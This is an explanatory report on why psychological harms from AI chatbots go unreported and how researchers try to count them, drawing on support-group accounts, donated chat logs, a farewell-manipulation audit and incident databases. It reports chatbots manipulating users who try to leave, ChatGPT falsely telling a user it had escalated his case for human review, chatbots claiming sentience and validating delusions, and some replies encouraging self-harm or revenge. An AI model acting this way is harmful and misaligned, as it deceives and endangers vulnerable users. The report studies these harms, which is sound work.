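# Measuring harm from chatbots when the people affected do not report it

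## The harms in question and why people do not report them

AI chatbots are programs that converse with people in text or speech. Most now run on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to produce plausible replies on almost any subject. OpenAI's ChatGPT alone has more than 900 million weekly users, according to *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). People bring it everything from office emails to thoughts of suicide. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI sell ongoing conversation with a character that acts as a friend, partner or confidant, and users talk to it for weeks or months.

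Since 2025, journalists, clinicians and support groups have described users who were worse off after long conversations with chatbots. Nobody knows how many such users there are. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) examined 185 accounts of such harm and noted that no surveillance data existed. Mills Rodrigo attributes much of this gap to company secrecy. But even if every company opened its records, the harm would still be difficult to measure because many of the people affected tell nobody.

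### Three harms

A chatbot-associated delusion is a fixed false belief that began, grew or hardened during chatbot use, whether or not the chatbot caused it. The press usually calls this "AI psychosis", but that term is too broad because psychosis also includes hallucinations and disordered thinking, and the published accounts mostly concern beliefs.

The best-known case is that of Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto. By his account in NPR's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), he asked ChatGPT a question about pi in May 2025. Within weeks he believed that he and the chatbot had invented a form of mathematics that could break encryption, and that the work had made ChatGPT sentient. He called government authorities in two countries to warn them. He stopped believing this only after he took the claims to Google's Gemini, which eventually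 told him none of it was possible. Brooks says he had no history of mental health problems.

Emotional dependence is attachment to or reliance on a chatbot at the expense of relationships, duties or the ability to cope without it. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, interviewed 16 people who had a romantic relationship with an AI companion as young adults. One woman began by venting about a mathematics exam. Soon she was texting the companion every night until she fell asleep, and she had given up video games and calls with her friends. Her use counts as dependence because of what it replaced, since long hours alone would not be enough. Dependence can also show in what happens when the use stops. Another participant, who could not stay "broken up" for more than a few days, compared the relationship to taking drugs.

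Manipulation is influence on a person's beliefs or choices that bypasses their judgment. Unlike delusion and dependence, it is something researchers can detect in a chatbot without finding anyone who was harmed. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) did this by testing how six popular companion apps reply when a user says goodbye.

The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, play the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers recorded the companion's next reply. They did this 200 times on each app, using a new account or conversation each time so that earlier chats could not affect the result. Two coders read all 1,200 replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. PolyBuzz produced a manipulative reply to 59.0% of farewells, Talkie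 to 57.0%, Replika to 31.0%, Character.ai to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, produced none.

A follow-up experiment tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a purpose-built companion chatbot and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered each person with either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative replies modelled on the audit, assigned at random. People who got the plain farewell sent 0.23 further messages on average.

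| Tactic | What the companion does | Share of the 374 manipulative replies in the audit | Further messages per person in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% | 0.98 |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving will hurt the companion | 21.1% | 0.93 |
| Pressure to respond | Pushes for an answer with questions | 19.8% | 1.46 |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something the user will miss | 15.5% | 3.60 |
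| Coercive restraint | Writes as if the user needs permission to go | 13.4% | 1.59 |
| Ignoring the farewell | Carries on as if nobody had said goodbye | 3.2% | (not in the experiment) |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies combined tactics. Curiosity explained why people stayed in the fear-of-missing-out condition, and anger accounted for some of the extra messages in other conditions. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after the goodbye and found that about three quarters of the users had said again that they wanted to leave.

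The paper's abstract describes "1,200 real farewells", but although the apps were real, the user was a language model. The audit also counts attempts at manipulation, and an attempt that keeps someone talking for another minute and a half is a small harm. The paper is useful here because it shows how often people objected. In the conversations that continued, 32.6% of the people whom the companion had "grabbed by the arm" reacted with discomfort or pushback, compared with 4.1% of those it had kept back by hinting that it had something more to say. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at detecting this second tactic. It held people longest and drew the least protest, so a complaints desk would have received almost no complaints about it.

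### Why people stay silent

Shame is the most obvious reason people do not report these harms, and interview participants often describe it. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants said the worst part of dating an AI was that "you can't tell anyone", because anyone he told would call him crazy. Another lies to his artist friends, who oppose AI, and hates doing it. A participant in *Large Language Lovers* (2026) told their adult children that they used AI for business and left out the romance. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) describes users who hide their relationships so that friends and family will not label them "delusional".

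These fears have a basis. Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) interviewed 20 long-term users of AI companions for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*. One had posted a screenshot of a conversation with her companion and deleted it within two hours, after strangers called her psychotic. She has since received death threats and rape threats. Another, a therapist, was called "double-crazy" by their own support group. The people who are most ashamed will not have answered the recruitment post, so interview studies of this kind probably understate the shame users feel.

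RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had turned to a chatbot for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed. The health-care outlet AJMC (2026) reported from the same study that 63.3% of those users had told nobody about it. These figures show how private this use is, but they don't measure hidden harm, because the question was about use and most use does no harm. The psychiatrist Tom Insel, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, said on Connecticut Public (2026) that people often take to chatbots the things they cannot discuss with others for fear of judgment. Chatterjee (2026), in *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, describes a 29-year-old woman who died after confiding her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot and keeping them from her therapist, her parents and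 her best friend.

Loss of insight is a different kind of obstacle. Clinicians use the phrase for a patient's inability to recognise that a belief is a symptom. People in that state have nothing to report, because as far as they can tell nothing is wrong. Brooks made many phone calls in May 2025, all of them about encryption. James, a man in upstate New York whom NPR also interviewed, spent $900 on computer equipment to free ChatGPT, which he believed was sentient, from OpenAI. His friends knew he was excited about some AI project but not how far it had gone. The belief itself gave him a reason for secrecy, since he thought OpenAI would shut the chatbot down if it found out. He recognised his own situation only when he read about Brooks in *The New York Times*.

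Relatives can sometimes see what the affected person cannot. In the accounts that Morrin and colleagues studied, relatives, partners and friends described loss of insight far more often than affected people did. Telling the person does not necessarily help, though. In *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who had come through such episodes. One theme in the interviews was rejecting family members' concerns.

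The distinction between shame and loss of insight matters when designing a survey or hotline. An anonymous form eases shame because nobody is there to laugh, but it doesn't help someone who believes they are on a secret mission. That person can answer truthfully only after the belief has weakened, which may take months. Otherwise, someone else has to answer for them.

Many users also value the relationship, and so see no harm in it or think the benefits outweigh the harm. Some do so while understanding the risks. The people Eom and colleagues interviewed described the risks fairly precisely but kept using chatbots, including one who said she was "not blind" to her emotional dependence on ChatGPT. Most of Chen and Hiniker's participants thought the relationship had been good for them overall, including some who described it as a compulsion. In the RAND survey, 92% of the young people who had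 sought a chatbot's advice found it somewhat or very helpful, according to HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 young people turn to AI chatbots*. They may well be right, and a researcher needs a better reason than distaste to overrule them. But their approval isn't enough to rule out harm, because a chatbot can win approval through flattery. Users can also remain attached to a chatbot after discovering that it harmed them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) closes with a message from a participant who felt betrayed by a chatbot but was still making excuses for it and talking about friendship.

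People may also keep quiet because they fear the consequences of disclosure. James goes by his middle name in the press because he fears repercussions at work. Dex, another man in the NPR story, uses an alias because he is going through a divorce. Job loss appears in 16.8% of the accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed, and loss of child custody is one of the outcomes that people could tick on the form. A relative of one of the support group's founders spent three weeks in hospital against his will. These losses followed from the episodes themselves, and none of the studies measured how many people keep quiet to avoid them. Still, a parent in a custody dispute would have an obvious reason not to want a written record of having believed that a chatbot was alive. Confiding in the chatbot can also have unwelcome consequences. When one of the people Eom and colleagues spoke to mentioned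 a feeling to ChatGPT, it switched to a more guarded tone and displayed a badge, which the person experienced as punishment. Users who learn to avoid that response may disappear from the companies' own records as well.

Some people try to report harm and find nowhere to do it. After his delusion ended, Brooks told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) reviewed more than a million words of transcripts and found that ChatGPT had repeatedly assured Brooks it had escalated the conversation for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not do this. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support staff about severe psychological harm, and the reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him. He wrote again and got a general note about chatbots making errors. A third attempt went no better. Participants in the study by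 Eom and colleagues had similar experiences with other companies. A Replika moderator responded with a "wall of legalese", and developers deleted critical posts. Support groups exist, but people have to find them by chance. The Pulitzer Center describes a man named Jim who had a mental health crisis while using Grok, another chatbot. Months later, he learned of the Human Line, the group Brooks helped to found, from a headline on a new phone.

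### What counts as a case

Before anyone can count cases, they need a case definition, the rule for deciding who counts as affected. Small changes to this rule can change the total a great deal. Four of the 16 people Chen and Hiniker interviewed made remarks suggesting that their companion might one day leave the digital world, perhaps to meet them in the afterlife. Such remarks could reflect a delusion, a religious hope, or just the way lovers talk. Under a strict definition, whether these people counted would depend on how firmly they held the belief when challenged and whether it had disrupted their lives. A loose definition would include all four. James would count under a rule based on beliefs but not under one that required a hospital admission. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, point to users who report "spiritual awakenings" that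 nobody classes as mental illness but that can still upend a life. Yang and colleagues want clearer terms because "AI psychosis" is a colloquial label for a very mixed set of experiences.

A count also needs a denominator, the group the cases come from. In the farewell audit, De Freitas and colleagues' main figure of 37.4% is 374 manipulative replies out of 1,000, excluding Flourish. With Flourish included, it is 374 out of 1,200, or 31.2%. Both are shares of farewells, and most conversations contain no farewell. In the three sets of chat records that the same researchers examined, users said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations. The share of all conversations that end in a manipulative farewell must therefore be much smaller than 37.4%. The share of users who ever receive one could be larger, since one person has many conversations.

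Epidemiologists also distinguish prevalence, the number of existing cases at a given time, from incidence, the number of new cases over a period. When both are stable, prevalence is roughly incidence multiplied by the average length of a case. Suppose 1,000 people a month develop a chatbot-associated delusion and each delusion lasts four months, the median length of symptoms in the accounts that Morrin and colleagues studied. Then about 4,000 people have such a delusion on any given day, and 12,000 develop one over a year. Dependence that lasts for years can be common at any given time even if few people develop it each year. Two researchers can publish figures that differ severalfold only because one counted existing cases and the other counted new ones.

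The last distinction is between harm during use and harm caused by use. Chatbots have hundreds of millions of users, so some will come to harm by coincidence while using one. Suppose that 20 in every 100,000 adults develop a first psychosis each year whether or not chatbots exist. Among 100 million chatbot users, 20,000 would then fall ill each year without chatbots having caused any of the cases. Causation can also run the other way. Several of Chen and Hiniker's participants turned to a companion because they were already lonely or under strain, so a finding that dependent users are lonely would not show that chatbots made them lonely. Individual stories, however many are collected, cannot show how much harm chatbots cause. Estimating that requires comparing users with similar people who do not use chatbots, or following the same people over time.

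### From cases to reports

The reasons for silence act at different points between a person's injury and a researcher's spreadsheet. Their combined effect is a multiplication:

*reports seen = true cases × share who recognise the harm × share who tell someone × share that gets recorded*

The detection fraction is the share of all true cases that a given source records. It is the product of three shares: the share of harmed people who recognise the harm, the share of those who then tell someone, and the share of those whose case the source then records. Loss of insight and attachment to the chatbot lower the first share, shame and fear of consequences lower the second, and the lack of anywhere to report lowers the third.

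Take some made-up numbers. There are 10,000 true cases. Half of the people recognise the harm, a fifth of those tell someone, and a tenth of what they tell ends up in a record:

*10,000 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 100 reports*

The detection fraction is 0.01, so 100 reports correspond to 10,000 cases. If only 5% of those who recognise the harm tell someone, instead of 20%, the same 100 reports correspond to 40,000 cases. Someone who read all 100 reports still could not tell which total was right, because the additional cases all involve people who said nothing.

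The RAND survey gives a rough idea of how low the share who tell someone might be. If 63.3% of young users tell nobody that they ask a chatbot for advice, at most 36.7% tell anybody, and they are more likely to tell a friend, who does not file reports, than a parent, teacher or doctor. The share who would tell someone in a position to record a *harm* is presumably smaller still, but that is a guess, and in the example above a fourfold error in the guess caused a fourfold error in the total.

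Trends in reports can have the same problem. If a newspaper story doubles the share of people who come forward, reports double while the number of cases stays the same. James, for example, approached the support group because he had read about Brooks.

The detection fraction also varies with the type of harm, because a hospital admission leaves a record regardless of the patient's wishes, while a lapsed friendship leaves none. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 cases are severe, and 5% of the severe cases and 0.5% of the milder ones are recorded. That gives 50 reports of severe harm and 45 of milder harm. Severe cases would be a tenth of all cases but more than half of the reports, so someone reading those reports would conclude that chatbot harm is usually severe.

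The formula treats every report as a true case and every person as reported once, but some reports will describe something else, and a husband and wife may each report the same episode. It also does not account for relatives, who may recognise the harm when the person affected no longer can.

Other ways of counting harm do not require all of these steps. People who are surveyed need not come forward by themselves, but they must still recognise the harm and be willing to admit it. Searching stored conversations does not depend on users recognising or admitting harm, but someone must judge from the text alone whether the writer is unwell. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this reliably, because two users can type much the same words in very different states of mind, and in psychiatry the patients at highest risk are sometimes the ones who say least.

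## Reports and chats collected through a support group

One way to reach people who do not report harm is to let them find each other before involving researchers. The Human Line Project, the Canadian support group that Allan Brooks helped to found, came about in roughly this way. It collected the 185 accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed and provided some of the chat logs in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. Both studies therefore depend on who hears of the group and decides to write to it.

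### How the group works

Etienne Brisson was 25 and running a house-painting business in Quebec when his uncle, an accountant, came to believe that an AI companion named AlisS was capable of love. According to The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*, the uncle cut off most of his family, and Brisson's mother eventually called the police, who took the uncle to a psychiatric hospital. He kept talking to AlisS from the ward. Patriquin's *Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI* reports that Brisson launched the project at the end of March 2025, while his uncle was still in hospital.

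Brisson started by searching Reddit for people with similar stories and sending them a Google form. He told NPR that he messaged about 25 people in the first week and got around ten responses, six of which described a death or a hospitalisation. Among the 185 accounts that reached researchers later, about a fifth mentioned a hospital admission and four described a suicide. Brisson had looked for people who were already posting about a disaster, whereas the later accounts came through a form on the group's website, so the drop doesn't mean that chatbots became safer.

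The peer group meets on the chat platform Discord. Harrison Dupré writes in *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions* that it had about two dozen active members in July 2025 and nearly 200 later that year. By mid-2026, The Hustle put the membership at about 400, with around 20 people at each of four weekly video meetings. At first the group was easy to join, and several people got in while still in crisis. They posted long texts about their delusions, often written by a chatbot, or argued with other members that the fantasies were real. Moderators now meet each applicant on a video call before letting them in.

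New members write an introduction explaining why they came. Some then only read for days, or attend a meeting with their camera and microphone off. Relatives have their own channel because people who have recently come out of a delusion may still half believe it, which is hard to hear for someone whose wife has left or whose son has disappeared.

People talk in the group partly because the other members have similar stories. Brisson told The Hustle that meeting others helps with "self-shaming" because members see that the others aren't crazy or stupid and conclude that they aren't either. Chad Nicholls, a software engineer whom Harrison Dupré interviewed, had spent six months believing that he and ChatGPT were teaching all language models to feel empathy. He saw Brooks on CNN, noticed that ChatGPT had made very similar claims to both of them, and wrote to Brooks. Relatives have other reasons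 for talking there. Marie, whose mother has a close relationship with a chatbot, told NPR that with the group she doesn't have to wonder whether her husband is tired of hearing about it.

The group is much worse at reaching people who still believe their delusions. Brisson and Brooks both say they succeed most often with users who have already begun to doubt. Brooks told Harrison Dupré that for every email from someone like Nicholls, he gets another from a person deep in an episode who insists that Brooks was never deluded and was onto something. These people would count as cases under most definitions, and they have contacted the right organisation. But they see no harm to report, and the video call would probably keep them out of the peer group.

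Lawsuits could also bias these reports. Brisson told The Hustle that his first reaction to his uncle's illness was that this would be "the next mass tort", and the group works with lawyers on cases against AI companies. Brooks is suing OpenAI. People who hope to win damages have a reason to blame the chatbot and leave out other problems, although that alone doesn't show that anyone has. Some researchers have financial ties that could bias them the other way. Morrin and a co-author declare OpenAI funding for other work, and the chat-log study received a gift from OpenAI.

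### The 185 reports

The form on the group's website collected 237 responses between August 2025 and February 2026. Of these, 137 were first-hand reports from people describing harm to themselves, and 100 were second-hand reports from people describing harm to somebody else. Morrin and colleagues, most of them at King's College London, removed blanks, duplicates and responses with too little detail, which left 95 first-hand and 90 second-hand accounts. They removed 31% of the first-hand responses but only 10% of the second-hand ones, so affected people were much more likely to send in something that researchers could not use. Of the 90 second-hand reports, 40 came from parents, siblings or other first-degree relatives and 27 from partners.

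The Human Line Project removed names and other identifying details before sharing the reports. Brisson is a co-author of the paper, but researchers at King's did the coding independently. Two raters with clinical experience read each report and marked every feature as present, possibly mentioned, not mentioned or explicitly absent. When they disagreed, Morrin decided. The published counts include only features marked as present.

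The raters found delusions in 102 of the 185 reports (55.1%). Fifty of those 102 reports also described the chatbot validating the person's beliefs. The most common theme, present in 47 of the 102, was that the AI was conscious. Of all 185 reports, 56.8% described social isolation, 33.0% the breakdown of a relationship, 21.1% a hospital admission and 9.2% financial loss. Only eight people had clearly recovered.

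How far can one trust the figure of 102? The two raters gave the same answer on delusions in 70.8% of reports, which means that they differed on 54 of them. Some of that agreement would have happened by luck, since two people ticking boxes at random also match now and then. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between raters, corrects for this:

*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

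A kappa of 0 means that the raters agreed no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means that they always agreed. For delusions it was 0.52, a little over halfway between perfect agreement and the agreement expected by chance, which works out to about 39% of reports. Some of the 54 disputes may have been about whether delusions were "not mentioned" or "explicitly absent", which would not change the count. Others must have been about whether the person was deluded at all. The paper attributes the disagreement to short accounts that often left out how firmly the person held the belief or whether they had tested it against reality.

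Kappa was higher for plain events, such as death by suicide (1.00) and hospital admission (0.74), than for whether the episode was the person's first mental illness (0.35). Raw agreement can mislead, as it did for harm to others, where the raters agreed on 93.5% of reports but kappa was only 0.27. Hardly any reports mentioned such harm, so two raters who rarely marked it would have agreed on almost every report, even if they marked different ones.

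### What relatives report and affected people do not

The first-hand and second-hand reports describe rather different troubles.

| Feature | First-hand (95 reports) | Second-hand (90 reports) | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% | 53.9 |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% | 37.9 |
| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% | 28.9 |
| Belief that the AI is conscious | 16.8% | 45.6% | 28.8 |
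| Delusions of any kind | 48.4% | 62.2% | 13.8 |
| Hospital admission | 20.0% | 22.2% | 2.2 |
| Beliefs validated by the chatbot | 37.9% | 25.6% | −12.3 |
| Compulsive use | 21.1% | 4.4% | −16.7 |
| Harm encouraged by the chatbot | 21.1% | 1.1% | −20.0 |

Morrin and colleagues give two possible reasons why the figures are higher in relatives' accounts. People may not recognise or report their own delusions, or relatives may write in about more severe or conspicuous cases.

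The data give some support to the idea that affected people lack insight. People who report their own harm from a chatbot have usually come to see it as harm. Second-hand reports described symptoms as ongoing in 26.7% of cases, compared with 6.3% of first-hand reports, so relatives were more often writing about someone who was still ill and would not have filled in the form themselves.

Severity explains the differences between relatives' reports and first-hand reports less well. Hospital admissions appear in almost the same share of both, but they should be much more common in relatives' reports if relatives mainly wrote about the worst cases. The shares are also similar for involuntary admission (8.4% and 8.9%) and loss of a home. Job loss and arrest are somewhat more common in relatives' reports, but the numbers are small (six arrests against three). All four suicides are in second-hand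 reports because the people who died could not report them. How noticeable the harm was to relatives is a better explanation, because much of what they report more often also affected them directly. For example, a husband notices that his wife has stopped talking to him even if she never sees a psychiatrist.

The questionnaire probably accounts for part of the gap. The form for relatives includes the question "Did they isolate themselves or stop engaging in real-world relationships?", with five possible answers. Isolation appears again in a checklist of harms, alongside divorce, delusions, psychosis and loss of child custody. Another question is whether the person had expressed that the AI was "conscious, alive, or a real person". A relative could therefore click an answer to report isolation or belief in a conscious AI, two of the largest gaps in the table. The form has no question about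 recovery, and none of the 90 second-hand reports was coded as describing it.

Affected people and relatives filled in different forms. A psychiatric diagnosis appears in 54.7% of first-hand reports and 8.9% of second-hand ones, but the second-hand form had no question about earlier diagnoses, so the difference doesn't show that relatives write about healthier people. The 53.9-point gap for isolation needs the same caution if affected people had to bring it up without a prompt. A fair comparison would use the same questions for both groups, and a better one would collect two accounts of the same episode, one from the person and one from a relative. The researchers would have struggled to match such pairs here because the group had removed the names.

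The pooled percentages also depend on who wrote in. The figure for isolation is 56.8% because nearly half of the reports came from relatives and friends. If they had sent only a quarter of the reports, with the same answers, it would have been 44%. Twelve first-hand reports came from people under 18, but only one second-hand report was about someone that age, so the collection has almost no reports from parents of teenagers.

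Relatives are also less able to report what was said in the conversation. Twenty affected people described a chatbot encouraging harm, but only one relative did. Relatives mentioned compulsive use less often too, perhaps because it looks to them like ordinary phone use. They also don't learn about some problems in time. For example, the parents of the woman in Chatterjee's article could not have reported the suicidal thoughts she had confided only to ChatGPT.

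### Chat logs from 19 users

Stored conversations show some of what relatives miss. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, a Stanford-led team asked people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically to donate their logs. The researchers ran an online survey from September 2025 to January 2026 and advertised it on social media, through public announcements and by word of mouth. Journalists referred some participants. Others gave their logs to the Human Line Project, which had identifying details removed before the researchers saw them. Users decide what to donate, or their families do if the user has died.

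The team kept 19 users' logs, all in English. It dropped files it could not process and logs with no sign of delusion. Every log in the study contains delusional material because of how the team selected them.

The 19 logs held 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, too many for a research team to read closely. One person accounted for 121,415 messages (31%), and the two heaviest users together accounted for almost half. Five people each gave a single conversation, the shortest of which had 125 messages.

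The researchers read samples from every log and drew up a list of 53 features to look for, which they cut to 28. Each feature applies to a single message. Examples are a user expressing suicidal thoughts, a chatbot attributing grand significance to the user's ideas, and a chatbot claiming to have feelings. A language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, then read each message together with the three before it and scored how well each feature fitted on a scale from 0 to 10. A score of at least 7 counted as a match for most features, and at least 9 for the most sensitive ones.

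By this method, 15.5% of users' messages showed delusional thinking. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages and attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5%. More than 70% of their messages contained flattery or agreement, though this category includes simply summing up what the user had said.

To check the model's labels for the 28 features, seven members of the team labelled 560 messages, three people to a message, without seeing the model's answers. Half of the messages were ones the model had flagged, and half were drawn at random. In the random half, which is more informative, the model flagged 49 messages and the human majority flagged 25, with 19 in common. The model's sensitivity was 76% (19 of 25) and its precision was 39% (19 of 49). These counts are small and pooled across all 28 features, but they suggest that the model's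 rates may be about twice as high as human readers' would be. Agreement was far worse for some features, and was barely above chance (kappa 0.08) on whether a chatbot had misrepresented its own abilities.

Two researchers read every message that the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged for suicide or self-harm and 82 of the 133 flagged for violence. This removed the false alarms but could not recover messages that the model had missed, such as those that used euphemisms.

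When users wrote about suicide or self-harm, the chatbot discouraged it or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how often the chatbot encouraged violent thoughts, with a third of cases in one passage and 17% in another. One user, who believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend, wrote that he would find a way to kill the people there. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back and then take revenge with her beside him.

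A questionnaire would not have recovered that exchange in such detail. Logs preserve the order of events, which people remember badly and relatives usually never saw. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely than usual to express it in return and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations also continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages at a similar point. Romance may keep people talking, or people who are inclined to talk for longer may be more likely to turn romantic. The logs show the order of events in a given conversation, but they can't establish which explanation is right.

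Chat logs can also include details that people leave out of their reports. In the support group's reports, 29.5% of affected people described a chatbot that claimed to be conscious. In the logs, the chatbot made this claim to 18 of the 19 users. Part of the difference is due to selection, because every log had to contain signs of delusion, while only about half of the first-hand reports did. But people filling in a web form will also not list everything the chatbot wrote, and they may not remember important parts of it.

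The researchers had no diagnoses or medical outcomes for the 19 users, and only four users gave any demographic information. Most logs also covered only part of a user's chatbot use. Because the logs didn't record what happened outside the chat, the team had to rely on journalists' reporting and on interviews that colleagues conducted with many of the same people.

### Why there is no prevalence figure

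These studies cannot show how common harm is. Dividing the 126 reports that mention ChatGPT by its 900 million weekly users gives roughly one report for every seven million users, but that reflects only how few people found the form and filled it in. Estimating the number of people harmed would require the detection fraction, which cannot be estimated from a form that people may or may not come across.

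The chat logs cannot be used to estimate how common the harm is. In the logs, 15.5% of messages from 19 selected people showed delusional thinking, and that rate would be the same whether those 19 were the only such users or there were a million more. Morrin and colleagues therefore call their findings "preliminary signal detection", a drug-safety term for spotting a possible danger before anyone can say how common it is.

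The group's running totals have the same limit. Stephen, writing for the website Sedona.biz, quotes a March 2026 *Guardian* article which reported that the Human Line Project had collected stories from 22 countries, including 15 suicides and 90 hospitalisations. The study of the web form, which closed a month earlier, includes four suicides and 39 admissions. The two totals cover different periods and probably different routes into the group, and the study excluded some responses. Neither total comes from a sample of a defined population, so the larger one is no better for estimating a rate.

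In the 86 reports that gave a month for the start of the harm, the dates cluster between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues point out that in April 2025 OpenAI released an unusually flattering version of its GPT-4o model and also let ChatGPT remember earlier chats, which could well be the reason. But the peak might also reflect when the form opened. It opened in August 2025, the same summer in which Brooks's story appeared in *The New York Times*, and people tend to report what has happened to them recently.

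The members of a support group are also unusual among the people who were harmed, in that they know what happened to them, want to talk about it and have found others who agree on the cause. Cult researchers had the same problem decades ago when they studied former members. The two studies can't be treated as independent confirmation of each other, because both recruited through the Human Line Project. Someone who filled in the form in the autumn of 2025 could also have donated a chat log, and nobody comparing the two collections could tell, since names were removed from both.

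## Incident databases, news reports and consumer complaints

Researchers who use incident databases, news searches and complaint files start with harm already on record, so they don't have to find participants as the Human Line Project did. But they can count a case only after it has become public, or at least official.

### How an entry gets in

Three public databases record harms from all kinds of AI, including car crashes and discrimination by algorithms. A research assistant found the first entries for one of them, the AI Incident Database, by searching Google, opening the promising links on the first three pages of results and adding those that described an event well, according to the database's history page. Anyone can now submit a report, and people are encouraged to do so even when they doubt that the event qualifies. By 2024 the database held more than 750 incidents and over 3,000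 reports about them, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024).

Editors decide what goes into the AI Incident Database, using the rules in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026). An entry needs a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or a near miss, and at least one source that supports the essentials. To judge the causal role, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. Psychological harm counts, and it need not be catastrophic. A false or offensive chatbot reply isn't enough by itself, so editors also look for something else, such as a user who relied on the reply or suffered psychological injury.

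The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an almost entirely automated system for finding AI incidents and hazards in news reports. Event Registry, a news-monitoring service, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into events, of which about 1,000 a day involve AI. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, discards the events that look irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents (actual harm), hazards (harm that could plausibly follow) and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the majority label is used. The OECD gives two different figures for how many incidents and hazards this finds, around 10 a day and 30 a day. It is still developing a form for public submissions.

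These two databases can count the same death differently. Suppose parents sue a chatbot company a year after their son dies. Editors at the AI Incident Database would attach the lawsuit to the existing incident. The OECD's software adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to show up as a separate event.

The third database is AIAAIC, short for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, lists it among the main databases. Like the other two, it draws on publicly available material. Given the word "Controversies" in its name, it presumably also includes public disputes where nobody has shown harm, so its totals are hard to compare with the others.

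None of the three appears to have a published count of its entries on psychological harm from chatbots. The AI Incident Database's preferred tags include one for chatbots and others for interests that AI can harm, such as privacy and environmental quality, but none for mental health, so somebody would have to read the chatbot entries one by one to produce a count. The count would also change whenever editors merged or retagged records, which is why Atherton and McGregor tell researchers to note the date they looked.

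### Why a private harm stays out

Take two invented cases. In one, a teenager dies by suicide and his parents sue, quoting his chats with a companion app. In the other, a woman gradually stops seeing her friends over a winter because she prefers talking to her companion, and she tells nobody. The editors' five questions go like this:

| Question | The teenager | The woman |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a specific event? | A death on a known date | A slow withdrawal with no clear start |
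| Is an AI system identifiable? | The lawsuit names it | Only she knows which app it was |
| Did the AI help cause the harm? | The parents' lawyers argue that it did | Nobody has argued anything |
| Is there harm? | Yes | Yes, if she or anyone else sees it as harm |
| Is there adequate evidence? | Court papers, chat logs and news stories | Nothing that an editor can read |

The woman's case could pass the first four questions, because editors can accept a traceable series of occurrences instead of a single event, and the threshold for harm is low. It fails the fifth because editors work from documents. They prefer court filings, official investigations and company disclosures, followed by independent journalism. They use a first-hand social media post as a last resort, when it is the only direct evidence and they can preserve or corroborate it.

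Her case could therefore enter an incident database if she wrote a post about it. She would first have to decide that she had been harmed that winter and say so publicly, and then somebody would have to submit the post while it was still up. Eom and colleagues' interviewee deleted a post within two hours. The OECD's monitor would miss her post even if it stayed up, because it takes only news.

Taking part in a study would not get a person's case recorded as an incident in the AI Incident Database either. The database files aggregate findings as "issues", its category for risks that nobody has tied to a specific event. The 185 accounts that Morrin and colleagues reported as percentages would probably become one issue and no incidents. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) described a backlog of submissions that did not qualify because the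 definition of an incident is "eventy", meaning that it requires a specific event. Emotional dependence is among the harms least likely to meet that definition. A delusion is more likely to meet it if it ends in an arrest or a hospital stay. James's delusion ended in neither, and it became public only because he agreed to talk to journalists.

### What the news covers

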